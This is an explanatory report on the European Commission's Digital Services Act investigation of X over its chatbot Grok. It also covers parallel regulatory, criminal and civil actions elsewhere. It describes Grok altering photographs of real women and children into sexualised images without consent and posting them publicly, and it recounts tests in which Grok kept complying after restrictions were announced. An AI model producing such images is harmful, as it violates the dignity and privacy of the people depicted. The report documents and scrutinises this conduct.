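# The European Commission's Digital Services Act case against X over Grok

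## How Grok was used to undress people on X, and what the company changed

The European Commission is investigating X, the social network formerly called Twitter, over its chatbot Grok, which answers questions and makes images. It opened the case on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU regulation that sets out what online platforms must do about illegal content and other risks. The case was still open in early December 2026. Most of the events behind it took place over about two weeks around New Year 2026, when users had Grok alter photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis, transparent clothing or sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

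Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, the company that develops Grok. xAI already owned X when the images spread. In February 2026, xAI became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and it has since also been called SpaceXAI.

Users could get an image in three ways. They could mention the @Grok account in a public post, usually a reply to somebody's photograph, and the account would post an altered picture in the same thread. They could use X's "Edit image" button. They could also use Grok's separate website and app (standalone Grok), which keep a user's images private unless the user shares them.

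Nudification, the use of AI to make a real person in a photograph look naked or nearly so, predates Grok. According to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026), it had mostly stayed on niche websites and Telegram channels and took some effort or money. Someone using a private app must still find somewhere to post the picture, whereas the Grok account both made the picture and posted it under the victim's own post, where her friends and followers would see it. Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, told Reuters that she saw notifications of the requests on a New Year's Eve photograph and assumed that the bot would refuse. When she protested on X, other users asked for more explicit versions.

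Requests to Grok usually came from people replying to someone else's post. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok's account on behalf of the European research group AI Forensics. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. Those figures cover every kind of mention, including ordinary questions. At least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image.

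### From image generation to the wave of New Year 2026

Grok gained the ability to make images in August 2024, when xAI released its second version. The first reports of users having it replace women's clothes with bikinis or lingerie date from May 2025. That August, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to standalone Grok, and a group of civil society organisations wrote a letter of warning. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that signed the letter, told Reuters that they had called the image generator "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized".

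In December 2025 an update let Grok edit pictures that users uploaded, and X made the same function available on the network on 29 December. Jaruszewski (2026) pointed out in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that neither the person in the photograph nor the photographer had to agree. On 31 December Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

A New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), used data from an analytics company to count the images that Grok posted. The count rose fourteenfold, from 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's posts to more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. The new editing feature and Musk's posts arrived too close together to separate their effects using these totals.

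### How many images, and of whom

Reuters made the earliest and smallest count. Its reporters read the public requests made to Grok during ten minutes at midday, US Eastern Time, on 2 January and found 102 attempts to put people in bikinis. Most of the targets were young women. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more. Ten minutes is too short to judge the scale well, as Reuters acknowledged. Most of the requests had disappeared from X within an hour and a half.

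Bouchaud's sample is larger and slightly earlier. It contains 20,000 images that the account posted between 25 December and 1 January, collected without filtering for content. Google's Gemini model classified each image by whether it showed a person, how old the person looked and how much they wore. About 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave the same proportions.

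AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 2% of the images, or about 400 of 20,000, showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. This was the study's most widely repeated figure, but according to a footnote, those people were not necessarily in minimal attire. Bouchaud went through that group by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women, some of them very young, in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes.

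Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh tracked Grok's X account for 24 hours from 5 to 6 January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Star, *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The other five leading websites for such material averaged 79 an hour.

Two estimates of how many sexualised images Grok had produced appeared on 22 January. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of Grok's images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and then checked some by eye. They estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women, which gives at least 1.8 million such images in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that Musk had sued over earlier research on X, estimated about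 three million sexualised images in eleven days, about 23,000 of them showing children.

The Center estimated the totals by scaling up from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 9 January. An AI-assisted analysis marked 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and 101 as sexualised images of children. Each sampled image represents about 231 on X, which gives estimates of 3,002,712 sexualised images and 23,338 sexualised images of children. Sampling error barely affects the larger estimate because it is based on nearly 13,000 images. The estimate for children is based on only 101, so sampling error alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low, giving a range of 19,000 to 28,000. Any mistakes by the AI tool would add to this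 uncertainty.

The definition behind the estimate of three million sexualised images matters more than the sampling. The Center counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, along with sexual poses and sexual fluids, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It did not look at the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not say how many pictures were edits of real people, how many originals were already sexualised, or who had consented, as The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* noted. The number of non-consensual intimate images (sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without their consent) must be lower than three million by some unknown amount.

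Still, the studies' estimates are fairly close. Over the periods studied, the Center's total averages about 11,400 images an hour and the New York Times's about 8,300. Oh's figure is 6,700 an hour, but it covers a single day and uses a different definition. All three cover Grok on X, and nobody outside the company could count what people made in private with standalone Grok.

None of these figures is a count of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the legal category for sexual imagery of minors. The Center included people who looked "clearly under the age of 18", and its researchers took steps to avoid viewing material that might be CSAM. Bouchaud expressly offered no legal assessment. Legal definitions usually depend on what a picture shows. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, for instance, covers depictions of sexually explicit conduct, or of a child's sexual organs for primarily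 sexual purposes, including realistic artificial images. A school selfie altered to put the girl in a bikini belongs in the Center's 23,000 but may well fall outside that definition. Other pictures probably fell under some country's law. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) says only that an image from 28 December of two girls who looked between 12 and 16 "could be" CSAM under US law.

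That image also produced a much-quoted "apology" from Grok. A user had prompted the chatbot to write it. xAI had issued nothing.

### The company's answer, and its restrictions

The company at first blamed the users who typed the requests. Musk wrote on 3 January, "Anyone using Grok to make illegal content will suffer the same consequences as if ..." X's safety account said much the same that day. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that the account neither apologised for what Grok did nor announced a change to Grok. xAI repeatedly replied to journalists' questions with "Legacy Media Lies".

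Treating a prompt like an upload means acting after the picture is public, so a lot depends on how quickly X removes it, and X's record is poor. One student told Bloomberg that she and her friends had reported altered pictures of her and never received an answer. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, told the press that X took twelve hours to remove an image of her altered to sexualise her as a 14-year-old. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still up. The lawyer Carrie Goldberg also objected to this approach in principle, telling Bloomberg that an ordinary platform hosts what others bring to it, whereas here the company's own system made the picture.

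X imposed its first restriction on 9 January (8 January, according to the New York Times), allowing only paying subscribers to request images from the Grok account. The number of images fell considerably, but the paywall did not limit what subscribers could request. AI Forensics found that verified users accounted for 22% of the account's images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. People who did not pay could still use the "Edit image" button or standalone Grok.

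On 14 January Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His statement covered only naked images of minors, and most of the pictures that researchers had counted on X showed bikinis and transparent clothing, so the counts do not directly contradict him. Reports about the standalone Grok app are harder to reconcile with his statement. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that tracks child abuse imagery, said people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

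Later the same day, X announced that the Grok account would no longer let anyone, including subscribers, edit pictures of real people to show them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". X also promised to block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal, but did not name those places.

Grok's output had already changed before the announcement. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half at the turn of the year to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. A paywall alone would not obviously explain that drop, unless subscribers wanted very different pictures from everyone else, so xAI had probably begun to filter requests. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women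 without their consent, still undresses men* reported that requests to undress men still worked.

Journalists at Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge found that the standalone Grok app and website still made photorealistic nude images of real people after the announcement, including in Britain, according to Futurism's running record.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reported the most systematic test, which Reuters ran. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave the chatbot fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced them for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had said that the subject was especially vulnerable, and in 17 that the purpose was to degrade. In a second round on 27 and 28 January,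 Grok produced such images for 29 of 43 prompts. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but the company would not say whether it had changed anything in between, and with so few prompts the drop could be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every identical or nearly identical prompt, so it was clearly possible at the time to build a chatbot that refused these requests.

By 19 March xAI had put Grok Imagine, its image and video tool, behind a subscription on the standalone website and app as well. In April, after an NBC report on sexual deepfakes, X's safety team said it bars users "from using our tools to undress real people".

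In June, Wired reporters looked through hundreds of public Grok Imagine links and found that dozens led to sexualised images and videos, "including those created without the subject's consent", as quoted by Social Media Today. Some showed celebrities, and one showed a member of the US Congress. The company did not comment, but the material disappeared soon after Wired asked about it. A search of public links cannot show how common such material is, and the site hides when an image was made, so some of the material may have been old. Researchers also told Wired that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and that fewer such pictures were turning up on X, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

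The evidence up to June seems to show a large improvement on X and a smaller, less certain one on standalone Grok. The company has published little that would settle the question. In June, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) concluded that the image tool had been released "without proper safeguards", and added that X and xAI had yet to demonstrate that the new safeguards worked.

In November 2026, X responded to new lawsuits from two American states by again blaming users. In a statement quoted in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), it said that those who tried to make sexual images of minors with Grok Imagine had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". That explanation does not fit the wave on X, where AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests had been enough, though it may be true of some people who made explicit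 material with the standalone tool.

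## The Commission's case against X

Although X blames the people who typed the requests, the Commission is examining what the company did before it gave users Grok's image tools and how it limited the damage afterwards. The DSA imposes such duties on very large online platforms, which are services the Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and X reports about 115 million.

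### What X had to do

A very large platform must manage its systemic risks, meaning those that arise from the design, working or use of the service as a whole. Article 34 of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires it to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" these risks at least once a year. It must also do so before launching any function "likely to have a critical impact" on them, which the Commission calls an ad hoc risk assessment. The article lists four groups of risk:

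- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as dignity, privacy and the rights of the child;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm in relation to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

In the assessment, the platform has to weigh how severe and how probable each risk is. Under Article 34(2) it must also consider how its algorithms, moderation and terms of use affect the risks, and how quickly illegal content could spread. For the editing function introduced on 29 December 2025, X would presumably have had to assess how likely users were to undress people in photographs, how much harm that would do, and how far the pictures would spread in public replies.

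Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. Its examples include redesigning a feature, testing and adapting algorithms, and protecting children.

The Commission's announcement appears to cite the wrong paragraph of Article 42, which deals with reporting. The full press release, reprinted by IT-Online, says the suspected failures would breach Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2). Article 42(2) is about publishing details of content moderation, such as the number of moderators and the languages they speak. The duty to send the Commission the results of a risk assessment is in Article 42(4). The Commission's public list of enforcement actions links only to a press release for the Grok case, so it doesn't show which paragraph the formal decision cites.

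The press release also refers to X's duty to "conduct and transmit" the ad hoc assessment before deployment. The law is slightly looser, because it required X to complete the assessment before deployment but only to send the results "without undue delay" afterwards.

The Commission can make this case without proving that any particular picture was illegal. Systemic risks concern a platform's design, functioning and large-scale effects rather than individual pieces of content, according to a summary of an EU report in eucrim, a journal of European criminal law. An edit that puts a woman in a bikini might be lawful in some countries and still harm her dignity and privacy. The doubt over how many of Grok's images were CSAM therefore matters much less here than it would in a criminal trial. But the large number of images does not prove a breach by itself, since a company can assess a risk carefully,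 take sensible precautions and still fail to prevent harm. And if the editing function was likely to have a critical impact, launching it without an assessment was a breach regardless of how people used it.

### How the case began

The Commission had been asking about Grok for months. On 19 September 2025 it sent X a request for information, including questions about antisemitic content the Grok account had posted in mid-2025.

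On 8 January 2026 a spokesperson said that the Commission had ordered X to keep all internal documents and data on Grok. The order extended an earlier one about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*, it was a precaution, and no investigation of Grok was open yet. The order expires at the end of 2026 unless the Commission renews it. Separately, Article 34 requires X to keep the documents behind any risk assessment for at least three years.

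The Commission opened the Grok case on 26 January and widened an older case against X the same day. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the new case as covering the "deployment of Grok's functionalities into X in the EU". The Commission wrote that the risks of this deployment "seem to have materialised".

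The older case dates from December 2023 and covers, among other things, X's handling of reports of illegal content and its recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts a user sees. X had recently announced that it would switch to a recommender based on Grok. The Commission is now examining whether X assessed and limited all the systemic risks of its recommender systems, including those from the switch. This question is largely separate from the one about Grok generating images that undress people, and X could be in breach on one and not the other.

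X's European company is based in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would normally supervise it together with the Commission. The regulator helped prepare the Grok case and remains associated with it, so the Commission can ask for its support and the regulator can use its own investigative powers in Ireland. But once the Commission opens proceedings, national authorities can no longer enforce the DSA over the same suspected breaches, though they keep their powers under other laws.

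### Is Grok part of X?

The case depends on X having been required to assess Grok's risks. Article 34 covers a platform's "service and its related systems, including algorithmic systems", as well as how people use the service. The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that these words cover Grok. Her article summarises a forthcoming study of the legal and technical links between X and Grok. She found that Grok comes in three variants and is either part of X's service or a related system, and she concludes that X should have included it in its risk assessments. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, a note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, simply treats both X and Grok as subject to the DSA.

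This seems right for Grok on X, since both the public account and the "Edit image" button work inside the network. xAI develops the model, but Article 34 covers the risks of the service and its related systems, whichever company wrote the software.

X's best argument probably starts from the law's definitions, which appear in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022). The DSA regulates intermediaries and defines "dissemination to the public" as making information available at the request of the user who provided it. The company's own system generates Grok's pictures. On a strict reading, then, X is publishing its own material when Grok posts a picture, and rules about spreading users' content do not apply.

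That argument has several problems. The user provides the request and often the photograph, so the picture is not purely the company's. Article 34 also covers risks to dignity, privacy and well-being that arise from the "design or functioning" of the service, whoever counts as the author of a post. And X would be contradicting its own public comparison of prompting Grok to uploading illegal content, which treats the user as the source.

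When the case opened, X instead referred to its statement of 14 January about restrictions on image editing, according to The News' *EU investigates Musk's X over whether Grok breached rules*. This has some force as a defence of its mitigation, because revealing images on X had fallen a great deal by then, but it does not show that X assessed the editing function before launch. X also could not easily say that the misuse was unforeseeable, given the reports of bikini requests from May 2025, the warning letter that August and the Commission's questions in September.

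Standalone Grok is much harder to bring into the case. The Commission's announcement refers only to Grok's functions within X, and neither Grok's website nor its app was on the Commission's list of designated services as updated on 6 November 2026. The Commission can designate a chatbot separately, as it did on 31 August when it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Unless the Commission treats standalone Grok as a system related to X, it could win the case with little effect on the website and app, where reporters continued to obtain sexualised images after X's restrictions.

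### What counts as an inadequate assessment

According to Vergnolle, none of the three yearly risk reports X has produced mentioned Grok, although X has been building the chatbot into the network since 2024. She found that the reports treated protecting minors mainly as a matter of checking ages and controlling minors' access to X. One report described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item", on the grounds that X had the risk under control.

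If Vergnolle is right about the reports, this is the most damaging public evidence against X. It does not quite settle whether X made an ad hoc assessment. X could have made one in December 2025 without the public knowing, because a platform need not publish the assessment's results until three months after it receives its next audit report. Vergnolle wrongly treats the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate for children as a count of CSAM, but her argument about the risk reports does not depend on that estimate.

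The Commission's preliminary findings in two other cases, which are provisional and open to reply by the company, give some idea of how it would judge such reports. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (November 2026), the Commission objected to the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender. When somebody repeatedly watches videos about weight loss, for example, the algorithm treats this as a sign of interest and recommends more of them. According to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), TikTok had not adequately assessed how its feed could draw people in like this. TikTok disputes the findings.

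The findings against Meta, published on 3 December, concern scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises the company for not properly assessing how severe and probable the risk was, and for paying too little attention to tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated endorsements by public figures. Meta's first four yearly reports had identified the risk, which stayed much the same throughout, and the Commission concluded that Meta had failed to learn from experience. It also objected to weak detection of fake accounts and poor tools for reporting scams.

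In both cases, the Commission expected the company to study a particular way its product caused harm, rather than state generally that the risk existed. X would do badly by this standard if its reports never mentioned Grok, since Meta had at least identified its problem. The bikini requests of 2025, like the scammers' tactics, were a known and repeated form of misuse. Still, these are the Commission's provisional views, and neither case is about material that a platform's own AI system made.

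### The Commission's powers, and where the case stands

While it investigates, the Commission can demand information, interview people who consent, and inspect the company's premises. Inspectors can require staff to explain how algorithms work. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for supplying misleading information or ignoring an order to keep documents.

In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before reaching a final view, if users face serious damage and there appears to be a breach. In January it said that it might do so "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service". The threat of interim measures can be enough to make a company change its service. In April 2024 the Commission told TikTok that it intended to impose them, and within two days TikTok suspended the TikTok Lite functions at issue. The Commission has announced no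 such step over Grok, perhaps because X had restricted the image tools 12 days before the case opened.

The case could end in three ways. X could offer commitments, and if the Commission accepted them, they would become binding and the case would close. The Commission could decide that there was no breach. Or it could adopt a non-compliance decision, its final finding of a breach. It would then order X to remedy the breach, and could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if X had acted intentionally or negligently. X would also have to submit an action plan and pay for an independent audit of the plan. If X did not comply, the Commission could add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

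Before any such decision, the Commission must send X preliminary findings, let it see the case file and give it at least 14 days to reply. The Commission must also take account of the views of the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. It may base its final decision only on objections that X has had a chance to answer.

The case had not visibly reached that stage by early December 2026. The Commission's list of 6 November showed no preliminary findings on Grok and no commitments. That list is incomplete (it omits the information request of September 2025, for example), but it records the preliminary findings in many other cases. On 3 December Vergnolle still described the outcome of the investigation as yet to come. A fine is therefore unlikely soon.

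Ten months without preliminary findings is not unusual, as the dates published by the Commission show:

| Case | Opened | First preliminary findings on the matter | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, transparency and deceptive design | December 2023 | July 2024 (7 months) | December 2025, €120 million |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | June 2025 (15 months) | July 2026, €550 million |
| Meta, scam advertisements | April 2024 | December 2026 (31 months) | None yet |
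| Temu | October 2024 | July 2025 (9 months) | May 2026, €200 million |
| Pornhub | May 2025 | March 2026 (10 months) | None listed by 6 November 2026 |
| X, Grok | January 2026 | None listed by 6 November 2026 | None |

The Commission promised to treat the Grok case "as a matter of priority", so an average pace is a little disappointing. The recommender investigation has taken far longer. It began in December 2023, and nearly three years later the Commission had listed no preliminary findings on it.

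### The €120 million fine and the American intervention

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, seven weeks before it opened the Grok case. This was its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. According to eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, the Commission found that X's paid blue checkmark misled users, that its public archive of advertisements was opaque and unreliable, and that it obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data. The decision did not deal with Grok or with X's risk assessments.

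An earlier infringement could still affect the size of a later fine, because the Commission has to consider whether an infringement is a recurrence. The DSA does not specify whether breaking a different duty counts as one.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's action plan for the advertisement archive and researcher access. The Board had considered the plan insufficient overall, mainly because of its audit measures, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). Despite this, the Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points that X must take into account. X has six months to carry it out, until about mid-January 2027. The plan does not restrict Grok, but eligible researchers should get free access to X's public data, and X's terms should no longer forbid them to collect it automatically. That would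 make it easier for outsiders to check what Grok posts.

X and Musk are asking the EU's General Court to annul the December 2025 decision. On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to join the proceedings on their side (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The Commission replied the next day that it was ready to defend its decision, and its spokesperson said the EU had a "sovereign right" to pass laws protecting its citizens (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). Vergnolle sees the Grok investigation as a test of whether the Commission will enforce the DSA under American pressure, but the US application concerns only the December decision, and the Grok case would continue even if the court annulled it.

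The judgment could matter indirectly if the court rules on how far responsibility for X extends to the people and companies that control it. Musk has brought one of the two court cases in his own name. A similar issue has come up in Ireland, where he is trying to stop a separate investigation into X's complaints procedures. The Irish regulator believes he has "decisive influence" over X, according to The Irish Times' *Irish media regulator believes Elon Musk has ‘decisive influence’ over X* (2026). The maximum fine over Grok is a percentage of the provider's turnover, so it could be far higher if the Commission is allowed to count the revenue of xAI and SpaceX as well as X's.

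## What regulators and courts did in Britain and other countries

The Commission's case largely leaves out standalone Grok, and other authorities had acted before it. Britain's online safety regulator, which has similar powers, opened an investigation two weeks earlier, with a similar gap in its coverage of standalone Grok. Data-protection authorities, French prosecutors and American states have since brought cases under other laws, some of which apply to making an image as well as publishing it.

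### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom, which regulates online safety in Britain, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. X answered in time. On 12 January Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, Britain's 2023 law on illegal and harmful material online.

The duties at issue require X to assess the risk that people in the UK will see content that is illegal there, and to update that assessment before making any significant change to the service. X must take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering "priority" illegal content, which includes non-consensual intimate images and CSAM, and remove such content quickly once it knows about it. It must also assess the risks the service poses to children and use "highly effective" age checks to keep them away from pornography.

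The duty to update the risk assessment resembles the DSA's ad hoc risk assessment and raises the same question about what X did before it launched the editing function. But Ofcom's case is narrower than the Commission's, which can also cover lawful material that harms people's dignity or privacy. The doubt over how many of the pictures were illegal therefore matters more in Britain, where Ofcom said only that they "may amount to" intimate image abuse or CSAM.

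Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. If a very serious breach continues, it can also ask a court to order payment providers and advertisers to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, said on 9 January that he had asked for "all options to be on the table". By 3 February Ofcom was stressing that the law sets a high bar for blocking and that a block could affect freedom of expression.

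Ofcom also decided to test the service itself. It announced this "behavioural audit" on 17 February, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* says the regulator's own researchers would use accounts and devices it controlled to access X and Grok on X in February and March, and record what they observed. Tests at that date could show how well the January restrictions worked, but not how Grok had behaved at New Year. Ofcom's later summary of the case gives no results from the audit.

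In May X made commitments to Ofcom about illegal hate and terrorist content. Digital Policy Alert lists them in its timeline of the Grok case, but Ofcom said they were separate from its Grok investigation (Figueiredo, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*, 2026).

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content, for reasons given in its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). Ofcom had found that accounts X had not verified as belonging to adults could still view pornography behind its age gates, but only in certain circumstances. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. When Ofcom raised it, X immediately changed the system so that the gates consistently block accounts that have not completed an age check.

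Ofcom then set aside the question of whether X had met its duties to assess risks to children, to protect them from harmful content, and to handle reports and complaints about such content. It made no findings on these duties and may return to them if new information emerges. The sexualised images of children remain part of its investigation, because those duties concern what children see, and CSAM is illegal whoever sees it.

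Ofcom's reason for the narrower case was that it should be quicker to finish. But the only change Ofcom has reported from nine months of formal investigation concerns a different problem from the one that prompted the investigation.

Ofcom said in October that it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. On 2 December it still listed the case as open and had published no newer update. It had not announced a provisional notice of contravention, the British counterpart of the Commission's preliminary findings. X would have the right to reply to any such notice before Ofcom made a final decision.

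### Why Ofcom could not pursue standalone Grok

Ofcom also questioned xAI in January and considered investigating it as the provider of standalone Grok. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" on standalone Grok because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots.

The Act broadly regulates services where users encounter one another's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. It does not regulate a chatbot at all if the chatbot meets three conditions:

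- people can interact only with the chatbot, and not with other users;
- it does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers;
- it cannot generate pornography.

Standalone Grok probably fails this test, since it can search the web and journalists have used it to produce nude images. But even when a chatbot falls within the Act, the duties about illegal content apply only to material that users share with one another or come across through search. They do not cover an image that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet.

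Suppose a man uploads a colleague's photograph to standalone Grok and asks for a nude version. He may be committing a crime, because creating or requesting such images has been illegal in Britain since 6 February. But if he keeps the picture to himself, the Act does not require xAI to stop Grok from making it. xAI may have to check that he is an adult, because the picture is pornographic. That check could keep children from seeing pornography, but it would not protect the colleague.

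Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI over those age checks, so Digital Policy Alert slightly overstates things by recording that xAI is outside Ofcom's jurisdiction. Ofcom had already fined an AI nudification site for lacking robust age checks. The Act can also cover images that users can share with other users of the same chatbot. It might therefore cover the public Grok Imagine links that Wired's reporters found in June, though a link open to anyone may not count as sharing between users.

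### Data-protection law

Data-protection law largely avoids this gap, because it can apply even if nobody else sees the picture. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, and altering it is "processing". Whoever decides why and how to process the data must have a lawful basis, treat the person fairly and build in safeguards. If xAI is responsible for the processing in the example above, its duties towards the colleague apply as soon as its system starts to alter her photograph.

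The companies could reply that the user makes those decisions and that they only supply a tool. This argument looks weak, though not hopeless, because the companies chose to offer image editing, decided which requests Grok would refuse and, on X, had Grok publish the results.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, opened investigations into X and xAI on 3 February, the day Ofcom explained the limits of its own powers. According to Ofcom, the ICO is examining the development and deployment of Grok. It will look at whether the companies processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they had appropriate safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

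Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry later in February. It usually takes the lead on X under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, because X's European company is Irish. The inquiry covers the GDPR's general principles, the need for a lawful basis, and the duty to design products with data protection in mind. It also covers Article 35, which requires a company to assess the impact of high-risk processing before starting it. The European Commission is examining a similar question under the DSA, and if X launched the editing function without any assessment, it may have broken both laws. Serious breaches of the GDPR can bring a fine of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover.

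Canada's Privacy Commissioner concluded in June that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law. The Commissioner was apparently the first regulator anywhere to find a breach over these images, but cannot impose fines under that law, so the effect depends on what the companies agree to do or what a court orders. Neither the British nor the Irish authority appears to have announced a result by early December.

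### The criminal investigation in Paris

French ministers reported Grok's output to prosecutors on 2 January, calling it "manifestly illegal". Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent extraction of data, and they widened the investigation to cover Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. On 3 February their cybercrime unit searched X's Paris offices with Europol, the EU's police agency. The prosecutors also summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, for questioning on 20 April. Musk did not appear. The prosecutors said absences would not stop the investigation.

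On 7 May the case passed to investigating judges, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings under formal investigation. French law requires serious or consistent evidence that a suspect took part in an offence for this status. It is not a conviction and does not always lead to a trial. If suspects ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation, so Musk cannot avoid this status by staying away.

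The judges seem not to have placed Musk under formal investigation by late August. Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reported then that Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was calling for that step in a book due out on 2 September.

Unlike the regulators' cases, this one could end in criminal penalties for the people who ran X. But Grok's images are only part of the case, and prosecutors might decide to bring charges mainly because of the older allegations about algorithms and data.

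By 3 March, Irish police had also opened 244 investigations connected with Grok, about half of them involving CSAM.

### National blocks

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines on 16 January. The Philippines lifted its block five days later, after xAI promised to remove specific tools. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X announced additional safety measures, and Indonesia did so on 1 February.

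The governments may have accepted too little in exchange for lifting their blocks. In Reuters' second round of tests, after two of the three blocks had ended, Grok still complied with most prompts. However, the reporters were in the United States and Britain, and the company may have applied stricter filters in Malaysia and the Philippines.

Japan tried persuasion instead. On 9 January officials summoned representatives of X's Japanese subsidiary and asked for improvements, but a week later they had received no answer. Japan's AI law has no explicit penalties, so the officials had little leverage over the company.

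### American states and other lawsuits

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced on 14 January that he was investigating whether xAI had broken state law. Nine days later, a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general demanded further action from the company, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026). They acknowledged that xAI's recent measures appeared to have reduced the number of sexualised images. According to the North Carolina Department of Justice, they wanted to know how xAI would make Grok incapable of producing non-consensual sexual images, remove existing ones, and give X users control over the editing of their content.

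Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX on 23 November. These were the first suits by US states over the images, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The states coordinated their cases but filed them separately, under their own consumer-protection laws. Both allege that the company promoted Grok as safe while knowing it lacked proper safeguards.

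American law broadly protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Consumer-protection claims give the states an advantage because they mainly target the company's own statements and product design.

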